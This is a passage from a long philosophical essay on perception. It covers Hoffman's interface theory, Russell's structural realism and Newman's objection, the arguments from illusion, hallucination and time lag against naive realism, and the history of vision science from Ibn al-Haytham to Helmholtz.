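Real animals also have more than one need. Suppose the creature has four percepts, and that it sometimes needs about 50 units and just as often needs as many as it can get, with each unit worth a point. If it sorts by quantity into four equal ranges, it averages 62.5 points when it needs about 50 units and 65.6 when it needs as many as possible. If it sorts by how close the amount is to 50, it averages 65.6 on the first need, but on the second it can only choose at random and averages 50. Over both needs together, sorting by quantity averages about 64 points, compared with 58 for sorting by closeness to 50.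 Hoffman could answer that the creature's percepts might change with its needs, and some probably do, since food looks better to the hungry. But the more needs an animal has, the more it gains from perceiving something that bears on all of them.

Other critics doubt that the winning creature fails to perceive the truth. One of them pointed out on Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog, that the creature represents payoffs accurately, so the simulations only show one accurate strategy beating another. Whether a patch is good for a creature is a fact about the patch and the creature. Hoffman can fairly reply that when most people say we see the world as it is, they have in mind properties like a tomato's shape, not how much good the tomato would do us. Still, this leaves him with a weaker conclusion than the desktop analogy suggests, since the creature's percepts do carry information about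 something real.

### Evolution and the snake

Michael Shermer asked in Scientific American how a more accurate perception of reality could fail to be adaptive. Hoffman answers that a person who sees a snake only needs to jump out of its way, and doesn't need to know how her neurons produce its image. That is true, but she does need to jump in the right direction. Hoffman can say that the snake's apparent position guides her as an icon's position guides a computer user. But a desktop works only because different icons correspond to different files, and because moving an icon into a folder reliably changes something in the computer. The desktop therefore preserves some of the relations among the things it hides, even if it shows nothing of what they are like.

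The argument also seems to undermine itself. We learned about natural selection by looking at finches, fossils and fruit flies. If these are only icons, it is hard to see why we should trust a theory about them. Allan (2022), in *Hoffman's Conscious Realism*, accuses Hoffman of refuting himself and misunderstanding evolutionary theory. The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* makes a similar charge and adds that the theory leads to solipsism, the view that a person can know of nothing but her own mind. The charge of solipsism seems unfair, because Hoffman needs a reality outside the creature to supply the payoffs.

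Hoffman has two replies to the charge of self-refutation. The first treats the argument as a reductio. The theorem starts from the usual assumption that perception estimates states of an objective world, and he takes it to show that selection would not favour such perception. But he cannot then keep evolutionary theory as evidence for his own view, and the same limit applies to Russell's use of physiology against common sense.

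Hoffman's second reply is that he needs only the abstract core of Darwin's theory, in which things make imperfect copies of themselves and some copies do better than others. This could be true of things outside space and time, and mathematicians can study it without observing any organisms. But our reason for thinking that *we* are products of selection came from observing organisms, such as finches. Without those observations, Hoffman has a theorem about possible creatures and no evidence that we are among them. It would be more consistent to hold that perception is accurate enough for biology and misleading in some other ways, which is believable but not very surprising. Hoffman is right to insist that evolution does not guarantee that perception resembles the world, but he has not shown that perception fails to resemble it.

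Hoffman goes further and proposes that only conscious agents really exist. Nothing in the theorem supports this, since a creature that perceives only fitness would do just as well in a world of unconscious matter. His proposal is a return to idealism, with many minds in place of Berkeley's God.

### Russell's inference to structure

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell tried to determine exactly how much a person can infer from her experiences. He began with a reason for believing that anything exists beyond them. When several people look at what we call the same table, their experiences fit together according to the laws of perspective, as if arranged around a centre. Newman (1928) offers an analogy in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*. Suppose someone treats small patches of a large white screen with a chemical, and a red pattern appears. If the red bits look like parts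 of a set of concentric circles, it is reasonable to infer that the circles continue across the untreated parts. Our experiences are like the treated patches, and Russell inferred that events nobody perceives complete the pattern.

To find out what these events are like, he used a principle that Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, quotes as "different effects, different causes". If the woman sees a red patch next to a green one, the causes of the two experiences must differ. If she can arrange the notes she hears from low to high, their causes form a series too. But she can't infer similar causes from similar experiences, because many differences on the surface of the sun make no difference to how it looks, even through a powerful telescope.

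According to Russell, we can infer only the structure of the external world. In Newman's explanation, two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that whenever two members of one system stand in its relation, their partners stand in the other's relation, and vice versa. For example, if we draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots with a line whenever those two people know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots and lines are nothing like people and acquaintance. Russell thought that we know the external world the way someone who sees only the drawing knows the people. Philosophers now call this view structural realism. Russell didn't say what things in the external world are like in themselves, and this later inspired Russellian monism, the view that these intrinsic natures are connected with consciousness.

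The principle shows only that when two experiences differ, their causes differed somewhere. The woman needs further evidence to place that difference in the tomato, because it could be in her. For example, a line drawing of a cube can seem to flip, so that its front becomes its back, when the viewer has changed but the page has not.

Hoffman's creatures show how little we might be able to infer from perception. When a creature that sorts by usefulness has two different percepts, the amounts differ, as Russell's principle requires. But if it also assumed that the order of its percepts matched the order of the amounts, it would wrongly place 10 units next to 90. Russell therefore needs to add that the order we find in experience reflects a simple order in its causes. Physicists can test this, and have found that higher notes go with faster vibrations, but their tests rely on other perceptions.

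### Newman's objection

Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, thought there was a worse problem. If we know only the structure of the external world, then we know only that there is some relation R such that the world, arranged by R, has structure W. Newman showed that a claim of this form has almost no content.

Take any four things, for example a tomato, a spoon, the moon and Bertrand Russell. Suppose that, according to some theory, the four things form a ring, in which some relation links each thing to exactly two others. We can make that true by listing pairs:

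- tomato and spoon
- spoon and moon
- moon and Russell
- Russell and tomato

In the logic Russell used, any collection of pairs like this one counts as a relation, so some relation arranges these four things in a ring. A different list of pairs arranges them in a star, with the tomato linked to each of the others and no other links. Four things make six pairs, and a list can include or leave out each pair, so if links run both ways, there are 2⁶ = 64 lists, which cover every possible pattern of links among the four. The claim that *some* relation arranges everything there is in a four-membered ring is therefore true whatever the things are like, as long as there are exactly four of them.

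The same reasoning applies to the whole world. If Russell was right that we know only structure, all we could discover would be how many things the external world contains. Everything else we know about it would follow by logic. This can't be right, because scientists had to find out whether matter consists of atoms.

Demopoulos and Friedman draw a further consequence in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. Suppose a physicist writes down her whole theory and replaces each word for something unobservable, such as "electron", with "something or other". The resulting sentence is true as long as the theory is consistent, its predictions about observations are true and the world contains the right number of things. So two theories that predict the same observations come out equally true. Russell had abandoned phenomenalism by 1927, but if he can claim only structure, he ends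 up very close to it again.

Newman anticipated the objection that the list of four pairs is not a real relation. If the four things are named *a*, α, β and γ, the relation of having names from different alphabets links *a* to each of the others and links no other pair, forming a star. This relation is more than a list, but it is trivial, and we could find an equally trivial one for any pattern. The structural realist then has to say that the world's relation is *important*. But if we know nothing about the relation except which things it links, we can't judge its importance. Rudolf Carnap met the same difficulty in 1928 and proposed treating something like importance as a basic notion of logic, which Demopoulos and Friedman find absurd.

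A more promising approach is to look for the difference in nature itself. In a related debate, as Landini recounts, G. H. Merrill argued that not every collection of things corresponds to a physical property or relation. A structural realist could likewise claim that some *physical* relation arranges the four things in a ring, which might well be false. But she then has to understand what makes a relation physical, which is not knowledge of structure.

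### Russell's concession

Russell wrote to Newman in April 1928 that his own claims about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial". He said he had never really meant them. He had always assumed that the events we perceive are continuous in space and time with the events we don't. Two events can overlap in space and time whether or not anyone perceives them, and Russell thought we could perceive this relation.

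This does answer the charge of triviality. Any four people form a ring under some relation or other, but we have to investigate to find out whether they form a ring in which each is acquainted with the next. Similarly, if we know what it is for events to overlap, finding that unperceived events overlap in one pattern and not another is a real discovery.

Newman had suggested much the same repair, but warned of two problems with it. We learn what overlapping is from pairs of our own experiences, and would have to extend the idea to the insides of atoms. And once Russell admits that we know one thing about the external world besides its structure, an idealist can ask why we should not know others, such as that it is mental. Demopoulos and Friedman object that Russell never explained how we know the extra relation, when his earlier theory seemed to rule out such knowledge.

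Landini thinks Russell conceded much less. On his reading, Russell needed only the assumption that external events cause our experiences and that different experiences have different causes. Landini also suspects that Russell left a "not" out of one sentence of the letter, although he admits the typescript shows no sign of it. The assumption about causes restores some content, since it could be false, but it concerns external events only as causes of experiences. It gives us little to say about how two events deep inside the sun are related, and physicists claim to know a good deal about that.

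*A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) extends the objection to every causal theory of perception, and inferential realists have reason to take it seriously. Their real-world hypothesis is that lasting objects in space cause our experiences. If "lasting", "in space" and "cause" each meant only "standing in some relation or other", the hypothesis would be very probable only because it would have so little content. Inferential realists therefore need at least one of these words to mean more than a pattern. Causation is the obvious choice, because they already rely on it when they say that anything outside them is responsible for their experience of the tomato.

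## What hallucination, illusion and time lag show

Inferential realists say that a tomato causes a person's experience of it but is not part of that experience, while naive realists say that the tomato is part of the experience. Philosophers have argued against naive realism by pointing out that things can look different from how they are, that hallucination is possible, and that light takes time to reach the eye. The argument from hallucination is the most serious of these.

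### The bent stick

Suppose the woman pushes a straight stick halfway into a pond, and it looks bent. The argument from illusion goes like this:

1. The stick looks bent to her.
2. If something looks bent to her, she is directly aware of something that is bent.
3. The stick is not bent.
4. So she is directly aware of something other than the stick.
5. The same account must apply when a stick looks the way it is.
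6. So she is never directly aware of sticks.

The argument from illusion depends mostly on the claim that if something looks bent to a person, then something bent is present to her mind. Howard Robinson named the general version the Phenomenal Principle. C. D. Broad defended it in 1923 by asking why a penny seen from an angle looks elliptical, rather than some other shape, if nothing elliptical is before the viewer's mind.

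Broad was right that this needs explaining, but the explanation doesn't need an elliptical object. Water bends the light from the stick, so the light reaches her eyes from roughly the directions it would if the stick were bent. Intentionalists can add that her visual system then represents a bent stick, which doesn't require anything to be bent.

C. J. Ducasse and Roderick Chisholm rejected the principle in a different way. According to their view, adverbialism, to have an experience of something white is to sense in a certain way, "whitely", just as to limp is to walk in a certain way. This view suits inferential realists who think of an experience as a state a person is in, like a headache. But in 1975 Frank Jackson raised a problem about combinations. Someone who sees a brown square and a green triangle senses brownly, squarely, greenly and triangularly, and so does someone who sees a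 green square and a brown triangle. Adverbialists have to explain what connects the brown to the square without reintroducing a brown square that the person is aware of. Inferential realists can avoid the problem by adopting the intentionalist account of experience.

Naive realists reject the principle too. Bill Brewer says that when white chalk looks red under unusual lighting, we are aware of the chalk itself, which in those conditions resembles standard examples of red things in ways that matter to vision. The stick resembles a bent stick in the same sense, and a photograph can show the resemblance. The Müller-Lyer illusion is harder to explain this way, because the arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, but measuring the lines in a photograph shows that they are equal. Brewer lets the relevant resemblance depend partly on how our visual system handles the light. That seems reasonable,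 although it means that how the lines look depends on more than the lines.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, French and Walters pointed out that the argument also has a logical gap. Even if the woman is aware of something bent that isn't the stick, she might be aware of the stick as well. A sense-datum theorist has to add that being aware of the bent thing rules out being aware of the stick, and it isn't clear why it should.

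A. J. Ayer supported the inference from illusion to ordinary seeing by noting that one can gradually become the other. If the woman slowly pulls the stick out of the water, her experience never seems to change from one kind to another. Naive realists can agree, because they think she was aware of the stick all along.

### The same brain state without the tomato

The argument from hallucination doesn't need the Phenomenal Principle:

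1. The woman could have a hallucination of a tomato that she could not tell apart from seeing one, with her brain in the state it is in when she sees one.
2. No tomato would be part of that experience.
3. The same brain state yields the same kind of experience, whatever caused it.
4. So when she sees a tomato, her experience is of a kind that does not have a tomato as a part.

The argument from hallucination requires only that a perfect hallucination be possible. The hallucinations that drugs and illness produce are usually less convincing. Revonsuo's and Pearce's appeals to dreaming rely on a similar premise, that dreams and perceptions are experiences of the same kind. Sense-datum theorists, adverbialists and intentionalists can all accept the argument's conclusion, so only naive realists have to find a flaw in it. Intentionalists, for example, say that the hallucination represents a tomato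 that isn't there.

Some philosophers deny that a perfect hallucination is possible. Logue and Raleigh describe one way to do this, which is to say that a brain in a vat is aware of something outside it, namely the parts of the computer that feed it signals. To let the brain explore an apparent tomato from different sides, some structure in the computer would have to behave much as a tomato does. But they also mention a brain that comes into existence by chance, in the same state as a brain that is seeing something. That brain would have no computer to be aware of.

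The other way is to say that the brain's experience would differ from seeing, and that the brain could in principle notice the difference. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that brains in the same state go on to make the same judgements. Logue and Raleigh think it requires an unorthodox metaphysics, in which facts about minds can explain some of what happens at the physical level. That is a lot to accept in order to maintain that the tomatoes we see are part of our experiences.

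Most naive realists instead accept that perfect hallucinations are possible and become disjunctivists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009), J. M. Hinton was the first to set out the position clearly. He argued that "I seem to see a flash of light" is equivalent to "either I see a flash of light or I am having the illusion of one", and doesn't describe a state that occurs in both cases. The person can't tell which case she is in, but it doesn't follow that she has detected something the two have in common.

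This is a good reply to anyone who infers that things are the same because they can't be told apart. The claim about brain states is harder to dismiss, because it rests on the general rule that the same immediate cause has the same effect, not on what the woman can tell. Disjunctivists answer that some events need more than the right cause. If someone's arm goes through all the movements of a handshake but nobody else is there, no handshake has taken place, even though the brain sent the arm the same signals. On their view, seeing a tomato requires a tomato, just as shaking hands requires another person.

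Scott Sturgeon thinks the natural explanation for everything seeing and hallucinating have in common is still that they are the same kind of state. A person ducks whether she sees a rock flying at her or hallucinates one, and ducking is equally sensible in both cases. Disjunctivists can say that she ducks when hallucinating because she can't tell that she isn't seeing a rock. That explains the ducking, but they still have to say something about what hallucinating is.

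### Martin's screening-off problem

M. G. F. Martin, himself a disjunctivist, showed how much trouble hallucination causes for disjunctivism. Suppose a woman needs only a certain brain state to hallucinate a tomato. That brain state also occurs when she sees a tomato, so whatever kind of experience the hallucination is, she also has that kind when she sees one, just as a woman who shakes someone's hand also moves her arm.

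When someone hallucinates a tomato, some feature of the hallucination explains why it is like seeing something red and round. If that feature is also present when she sees a real tomato, it seems to explain what seeing is like as well, leaving nothing for the tomato itself to explain. In Martin's terms, the kind of experience she has when hallucinating threatens to "screen off" the tomato. Naive realists can't easily accept this, because they want the tomato's own redness to explain what seeing it is like.

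Martin answers that seeing and hallucinating do share something, but that it has no positive nature of its own. On his view, what a perfectly matching hallucination is like consists only in its being indistinguishable, by introspection, from seeing a tomato. Seeing a tomato trivially has this property too, since nobody can distinguish a thing from itself. But the property can explain something only because seeing a tomato already explains it.

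Suppose a guard lets a man into a building because his forged badge looks just like a real one. The forgery works only because real badges get people in. It would be a mistake to conclude, from the fact that the two look the same, that being real plays no part in why real badges get people in. If Martin is right, the worry that the hallucination leaves the tomato with no explanatory role rests on the same mistake.

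Susanna Siegel objects that a dog can hallucinate but can't introspect, so even a dog hallucinating a bone is in no position to know that it isn't seeing a tomato. Martin replies that he means what introspection could reveal in principle, not what a particular creature could find out. We can likewise call something invisible without having a particular viewer in mind.

That reply may deal with the dog, but Mark Johnston raises a deeper objection. He points out that a person can become acquainted with a quality such as redness by hallucinating it, so someone who had never seen anything red could learn what red looks like this way. It is hard to see how she could learn this if the only relevant feature of her hallucination were that she couldn't tell it apart from seeing something red. The hallucination seems to need qualities of its own for her to learn from.

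Other disjunctivists have tried to avoid Martin's view. William Fish says that a hallucination is a state that produces the same effects as seeing, such as the belief that one sees a tomato, and that there may be nothing it is like to have a hallucination. Few people who have had a vivid one will believe this. Ori Beck and Farid Masrour allow that what it is like to hallucinate can match what it is like to see, and say the difference lies in the relation to the object. This is more plausible, but it gives the object a smaller role in explaining what seeing is like. *The "screening-off" argument for epistemic disjunctivism* argues that Martin overlooked the possibility that some matching hallucinations are subjective and others represent something.

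### What the experiments show

Nobody has produced the perfect hallucination that the argument requires, but researchers have produced visual experiences by acting directly on the brain or the retina. They have also studied how people mistake imagining for seeing.

Eduardo Fernández and colleagues implanted 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for about 16 years, and left them in place for six months. In *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array inserted in human occipital cortex* (2021), they reported that small currents made her see spots of light. The average threshold for seeing a spot with a single electrode was about 67 microamperes. When they stimulated several electrodes together, she could identify some letters.

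In *Facephenes and rainbows* (2017), Gerwin Schalk and colleagues produced more elaborate experiences in a patient who already had electrodes along the underside of his brain for medical reasons. Stimulating an area that responds strongly to faces made him see a face on whatever he was looking at, and stimulating a nearby area that responds to colour made him see rainbows. He said the object itself otherwise looked the same.

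These results support the first step of the argument from hallucination, since they show that activity in the cortex can produce a visual experience with no matching object in front of the eyes. They leave open whether seeing and hallucinating are the same kind of experience. A spot of light or a fleeting face is easy to tell apart from an ordinary scene. Even a hallucination that perfectly matched an ordinary scene would not settle the question, because most disjunctivists already expect that the right stimulation would produce one. They disagree with their opponents about how to classify such a hallucination, and the patient can't settle that by describing what she sees.

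James Fong and colleagues intervened at an earlier stage of vision, in the eye. People with normal colour vision have three classes of cone, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. Normally, any light that stimulates the medium-wavelength cones also stimulates at least one other class. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (2025), the researchers mapped the cones in small patches of retina in five people and aimed tiny doses of laser light at the medium-wavelength cones, correcting for the eye's constant movement. The participants saw a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen before, which the researchers named "olo". They had to add white to it before they could match it with light of a single wavelength. When the researchers aimed the laser slightly off target, participants saw the laser's usual green.

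This experiment also leaves the shared-kind premise open. The laser light was really there, so the researchers were not comparing a hallucination with seeing. But the same laser looked green or olo depending on which cones absorbed its light, which counts against any naive realist who thinks the colour we experience depends only on the thing we see. Naive realists who think the perceiver also helps determine what an experience is like, as Logue does, can accept this.

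In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023), Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming studied a more ordinary confusion. They asked more than 600 people online to imagine patterns of stripes while looking at a noisy screen, where faint real stripes sometimes appeared. Each person judged only once whether the stripes were real, because people answer differently when they know real ones are coming. Participants were more likely to report seeing real stripes when they had been imagining the same pattern. Dijkstra and Fleming concluded that the brain mixes imagined and perceived signals, and that people judge something real when the combined signal is strong enough.

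Dijkstra and colleagues followed this up with brain scans of 26 people in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025). Participants looked for a faint pattern that appeared on half of the trials, while imagining either that pattern or a different one. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, predicted whether they would judge the pattern to be real, whether or not it was. The activity was usually weaker for imagined patterns, but when someone very vividly imagined the pattern they were looking for, it could be strong enough for them to report a pattern that wasn't there. Activity in the anterior insula, a region further forward, rose along with these judgements.

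These two studies give the shared-kind premise some support. They suggest that seeing and imagining draw on a common signal, which makes it harder to believe that seeing a pattern has nothing relevant in common with wrongly thinking one sees it. But two experiences could share a signal without being the same kind of experience. Keith Allen, a naive realist, thinks that hallucination is a degenerate form of imagination, so he could welcome the finding that people sometimes take imagining for seeing. The stripes were also faint, and participants only had to say whether they were there. Making a mistake in that task is very different from being unable to tell a hallucinated kitchen from a real one.

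Tyler Burge thinks disjunctivism conflicts with vision science as a whole, because vision scientists explain a perceptual state by the proximal stimulus and the processing that follows, whether or not the usual distal object is there. That is a good reason to think seeing and hallucinating share a state. A disjunctivist can accept this and still deny that seeing consists only of the shared state.

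### Seeing what has gone

If the sun vanished, we would go on seeing it for about eight minutes. The time-lag argument starts from cases like this:

1. A person can look at the sky and see a star that no longer exists.
2. Nobody can be directly aware of what no longer exists.
3. So she is not directly aware of the star.
4. Seeing a tomato is the same sort of process with a shorter delay, so the same account must apply.
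5. So she is never directly aware of the things she sees.

The Stanford Daily's *Old light* (2026) points out that nearly all the stars we can see without a telescope still exist, because they last for millions or billions of years and the light from most of them has travelled for a few thousand at most. But the time-lag argument requires only that a star could cease to exist before its light reaches us. The woman also sees her tomato after a delay. Light crosses a metre in about three billionths of a second, but signals from the retina take about a twentieth of a second to reach the visual cortex, more than ten million times as long. Someone could in principle destroy the tomato before those signals arrive.

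Seeing a star that no longer exists is not a problem if the experience is distinct from the star that causes it. Chisholm thought that seeing an extinct star is no more paradoxical than its leaving a mark on a photographic plate. The claim that nobody can be directly aware of what no longer exists is a problem only if the object seen is part of the seeing. Moran, in *Naïve Realism, Seeing Stars, and Perceiving the Past*, argues that naive realists must accept this claim, since something that doesn't exist can't be part of anything that does.

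Moran argues against two replies. The first is that the person is directly aware of the star's light, which has just arrived. But if someone destroyed a vase of flowers while light from it was travelling to her eyes, no visible patch of light would remain for her to be aware of. The second is that she is hallucinating the star. But nothing has gone wrong with her eyes or brain, and all seeing involves some delay, so this reply might imply that all seeing is hallucination.

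Moran concludes that naive realists should be eternalists, who hold that past things exist just as much as present ones. The person then sees the star itself, as it was. According to *Special Relativity and the Time-Lag Argument*, George Pitcher had earlier replied that direct realism requires the objects we perceive to be external, but not to exist now. If Moran is right, a naive realist can say this only if the past is real. A theory that claims to respect common sense about seeing would then have to reject the common view that only the present exists. Moran also admits that there is something illusory about seeing the star, because it looks as though it is there now.

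da Silva (2026), in *Spacetime and perception*, answers the argument with special relativity, according to which observers who move relative to each other can disagree about whether two distant events happen at the same time. Suppose that a star 1,000 light-years away exploded 100 years ago by our reckoning. For a traveller who passes the Earth at more than a tenth of the speed of light, heading away from the star, it has not exploded yet. So "the star no longer exists" is not simply true or false. But all observers agree on whether light from a given event could be reaching someone at the moment when she looks up, and da Silva makes this the condition for an object to be part of her experience.

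The relativity of simultaneity helps naive realists more with stars than with tomatoes. Suppose that someone destroys a tomato a fiftieth of a second before a woman's experience of it begins. Light from the wreckage has had enough time to reach her by then, so all observers agree that the tomato was destroyed before the experience began. A naive realist could follow Johnston and say that seeing is the whole process from the tomato to the brain, which began while the tomato still existed. But then seeing a star 1,000 light-years away takes 1,000 years, and most of that process happens before the person who sees the star is born.

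In *Perceiving external things and the time-lag argument*, Power thinks, probably rightly, that the time-lag argument is less compelling than it first seems. It doesn't refute naive realism, but it commits naive realists to views about time that their rivals don't need.

### From experience to belief

The argument from illusion is a weak objection to naive realism because nearly everyone now rejects its main premise. The argument from hallucination is stronger. Naive realists have to deny that a perfect hallucination is possible, agree with Martin that there is almost nothing to it beyond being indistinguishable from seeing, or accept that something other than the tomato explains much of what seeing is like. Each position is coherent but harder to believe than the intentionalist's view that the woman's experience represents a tomato and could have occurred without one.

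An inferential realist might take this as proof that the woman infers that there is a tomato. If her experience could be just the same without one, it seems that her evidence must be neutral about whether a tomato is there, and that she needs an argument to conclude that it is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lyons separates the steps in the traditional sceptical argument that make this look inevitable. The first is that only appearances are directly present to the mind. The second is that our perceptual beliefs are not justified unless we have a good reason to think that appearances are accurate, and the third is that we have no such reason. Lyons notes that the sceptical conclusion follows from the second and third steps alone. The first matters only because it makes the demand for a good reason seem plausible.

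Pryor could accept that seeing and hallucinating are experiences of the same kind and still reject that demand, since he thinks even a hallucination can give the woman immediate justification for a false belief. A sense-datum theorist can agree with him. The electrode and dead-star cases show that experience can mislead us. To show that belief in the tomato rests on inference, an inferential realist must also argue that an experience that could mislead us cannot justify a belief without further support.

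## How perception science moved from visual rays to inference

Another argument against naive realism draws on the history of vision science. According to this argument, people once thought of seeing as a kind of contact with objects, until discoveries about light, eyes and nerves revealed a series of stages between the perceiver and the object. By the late nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz was describing perception as inference. Russell summarized much the same history when he remarked that naive realism leads to physics, which refutes it. Wilhelm Wundt, who was Helmholtz's assistant at Heidelberg, gave a longer version in 1859. According to Hatfield (2018), in *Helmholtz and Philosophy*, Wundt thought that theories of vision begin with a naive objectivity, which does not distinguish how things are from how they appear, and end by deriving everything from the perceiver.

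### Rays and forms

Ancient writers disagreed about whether we see because something leaves the eye or because something enters it. Most mathematicians followed Euclid and Ptolemy, who thought that rays leave the eye in straight lines and form a cone, with its tip in the eye and its base on the object. Aristotle's followers thought that the object's "form" travels to the eye through air or another transparent medium. The mathematicians could use geometry to explain why distant things look small, but unlike the Aristotelians, they had to explain how anything gets from an eye to a star.

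Each theory also closely connected the perceiver with the object. A ray that reaches a tomato more or less touches it, and an eye that receives the tomato's form takes on something that belongs to the tomato.

Ibn al-Haytham tried to settle the dispute in his *Optics*, probably written in the 1020s. *Ibn al-Haytham (d. ca. 432/1040) on Vision* (Hogendijk and Sabra 2024) presents his argument against visual rays. If what leaves the eye is a body, then whenever someone looks up at the stars, a body from her eyes fills all the space between the earth and the sky, yet her eyes lose nothing. He thought this absurd. If it is not a body, he argued, it cannot sense anything, because only living bodies have sensation.

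A ray theorist could reply that the eye does the sensing and the ray only brings something back to it. Ibn al-Haytham answered that the air already carries light and colour from the object to the eye, whether or not anything leaves the eye. The rays are therefore unnecessary, and he thought no one should conjecture a thing without a reason. He rejected them because a theory without them explained just as much, which is the kind of abduction that inferential realists rely on. He kept the mathematicians' geometry, though, by treating their rays as imaginary lines along which light reaches the eye.

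In Ibn al-Haytham's own theory, sunlight strikes an apple, and every lit point on its surface then gives off light in all directions. Light from each point therefore reaches every part of the front of the eye, which ought to produce a blur. He solved this by proposing that we see each point only by the one ray that meets the eye at a right angle.

He also thought that light alone was not enough for seeing an apple as an apple. We perceive only an object's light and colour by pure sensation, and perceive its shape, size, position and movement "by inference and signs". We recognise what the object is when a faculty of judgement compares its form with remembered forms of things seen before. This happens so quickly that the match is sometimes wrong, and we notice the mistake only when we look again.

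Inference had a place in the theory of vision more than eight centuries before Helmholtz, but Ibn al-Haytham was not an inferential realist. He held that the light and colour we sense are in the surface of the object. His argument seriously weakened the idea that seeing is a kind of touching, but not the idea that the red we see belongs to the apple.

### Kepler's upside-down picture

In 1604, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found a better solution to the problem of blur. He worked out that the eye bends the light from each point of an object so that it meets again at a single point on the retina. This meant the eye didn't have to ignore all but one ray from each point, which Ibn al-Haytham had supposed it did. The resulting picture is sharp, but upside down and reversed from left to right.

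Earlier theorists, including Leonardo da Vinci, had found that the geometry led to an inverted image and assumed there was an error, because we see the world the right way up. Hektoen International (2019) attributes Kepler's success to treating the eye simply as an optical instrument and following the light wherever it went. Each point in the inverted image keeps its relations to the other points.

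Kepler left it to the "Physicists" to explain what happens after light reaches the retina. In a passage that appears in English in Rekveld's *Kepler on the camera eye*, he wonders whether the picture travels into the brain and appears "before the tribunal of the soul", or whether the visual faculty comes down to the retina to meet it.

On both of these suggestions, something inside the person receives the picture. If it did so by looking, it would see everything upside down. But the woman in her kitchen looks at a tomato, not at her retina. Light from the top of the tomato lands low on her retina, and that stimulation only needs to guide her eyes and hand upwards. The inverted picture is therefore awkward for anyone who believes in an inner viewer, but not for someone who says that the woman simply sees the tomato.

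Kepler's discovery also fits badly with a history in which each step moves vision further into the mind. According to *Ptolemy, Alhazen, and Kepler and the Problem of Optical Images* (2008), almost all visual theorists before Kepler thought of optical images as subjective constructs. Kepler's pictures were physical and could fall on a sheet of paper.

### Descartes on resemblance

In his *Optics* of 1637, Descartes explained how to check Kepler's result. The experimenter cuts away the membranes at the back of an ox's eye, covers the hole with something thin and white, such as paper or eggshell, and fits the eye into the shutter of a dark room. A small inverted picture of the scene outside appears on the covering.

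Descartes thought that the nerves pass some version of the retinal image to the brain. But he denied that we see by means of its resemblance to the object, as if we had another pair of eyes inside the brain to look at it. He compared seeing to the way a blind man uses a stick. Nothing like a stone travels up the stick, but the man can tell stones from mud by how the stick moves in his hand. An engraving can make us think of forests and battles although it is only ink on paper, and the engraver often has to draw an oval to represent a circle. Words don't resemble what they stand for at all. Descartes concluded that movements in the nerves could give us sensations of light and colour without resembling the object or the sensation. He also observed that people who are hit in the eye see flashes, even in the dark.

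These examples show that signals don't need to resemble their causes, which removed the main reason for believing that forms travel from objects into the eye. They are a weaker objection to direct realism, because we would ordinarily say that the blind man feels the stones with his stick, not that he feels his hand and infers the stones. Descartes drew a different lesson, and Reid blamed him for the theory that we are immediately aware only of our ideas.

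Descartes also changed which qualities seemed secure. Ibn al-Haytham had thought that we sense an apple's colour and infer its shape. Descartes held that bodies really have shapes but lack colour as we experience it.

### Müller's law

Johannes Müller, who taught Helmholtz in Berlin, gave this line of thought an experimental basis in his handbook of physiology (1833–40). Charles Bell and François Magendie had shown that some nerves serve sensation and others control the muscles. The encyclopedia article *Müller, Johannes* explains that Müller went further and assigned each sensory nerve its own quality, such as colour for the optic nerve and sound for the auditory nerve. His law of specific nerve energies states that the kind of sensation depends on which nerve is excited, not on what excites it.

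When light excites the optic nerve, we have a sensation of light. An electric current through the eye, a blow to the eyeball, and the strain on the nerve when the eyes move quickly all have the same effect. Müller showed that a blow doesn't produce actual light inside the eye, though people had long thought it must. The same cause can also produce different sensations through different nerves. Radiation that we see as light feels warm on the skin, and vibrations of the air that we hear as sound can feel like a flutter.

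Müller used these results against what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* calls the "projection" theory, on which objects act on the nerves like a key pressed into wax. He also pointed out that we usually see one upright scene, although each eye forms its own upside-down image. The projection theory can't explain this.

Müller then drew a much bolder conclusion. In a passage quoted by the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, he wrote that perception conveys to our consciousness "a quality or circumstance of our nerves" that has an external cause, not a quality of anything outside the body. This doesn't follow from his experiments. A smoke alarm makes the same noise for a fire, burnt toast or a wiring fault, but that doesn't mean it can only detect the state of its own wiring. The psychologist J. J. Gibson objected that Müller had built his theory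 on an atypical case. Gibson said a person may sometimes be aware of the state of a nerve, but is more likely to be aware of patterns in the stimulation that indicate its cause, whichever nerves are firing.

Isaac (2019), in *Realism without Tears I*, makes a related distinction between the parts of Müller's doctrine that summarise data and the parts that follow from the data only with the help of methodological assumptions. The claim about what perception conveys surely belongs to the second group. Isaac also argues that the doctrine need not lead to idealism or scepticism, and that Müller himself was a structural realist. Müller thought that we notice regularities among our sensations and draw general principles from them. In this way we learn how external bodies behave and affect one another without learning their natures, just as Newton found the law of gravity without claiming to know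 what gravity is.

### How fast a nerve works

Müller had doubted that anyone would ever measure the speed of a nerve signal. Helmholtz measured it in the winter of 1849–50. He removed a frog's calf muscle and the nerve that controls it, and set up two electric circuits so that one switch started both. One circuit gave the nerve a shock. The other sent a current through a galvanometer until the muscle contracted and cut the current off. The longer the current lasted, the further the galvanometer's needle swung.

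Helmholtz then applied the shock to a point on the nerve further from the muscle. The muscle contracted slightly later, and he attributed the extra time to the signal's longer path. The signal took between 0.0014 and 0.0020 seconds to travel 50 to 60 millimetres, a speed of roughly 25 to 43 metres per second.

He also tried the method on people, giving them a weak shock on the skin and asking them to move a hand or their teeth as soon as they felt it. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, the difference in reaction time between shocks to the big toe and shocks to the base of the spine implied a speed of 62.1 metres per second. Comparing the finger with the neck gave 61.0.

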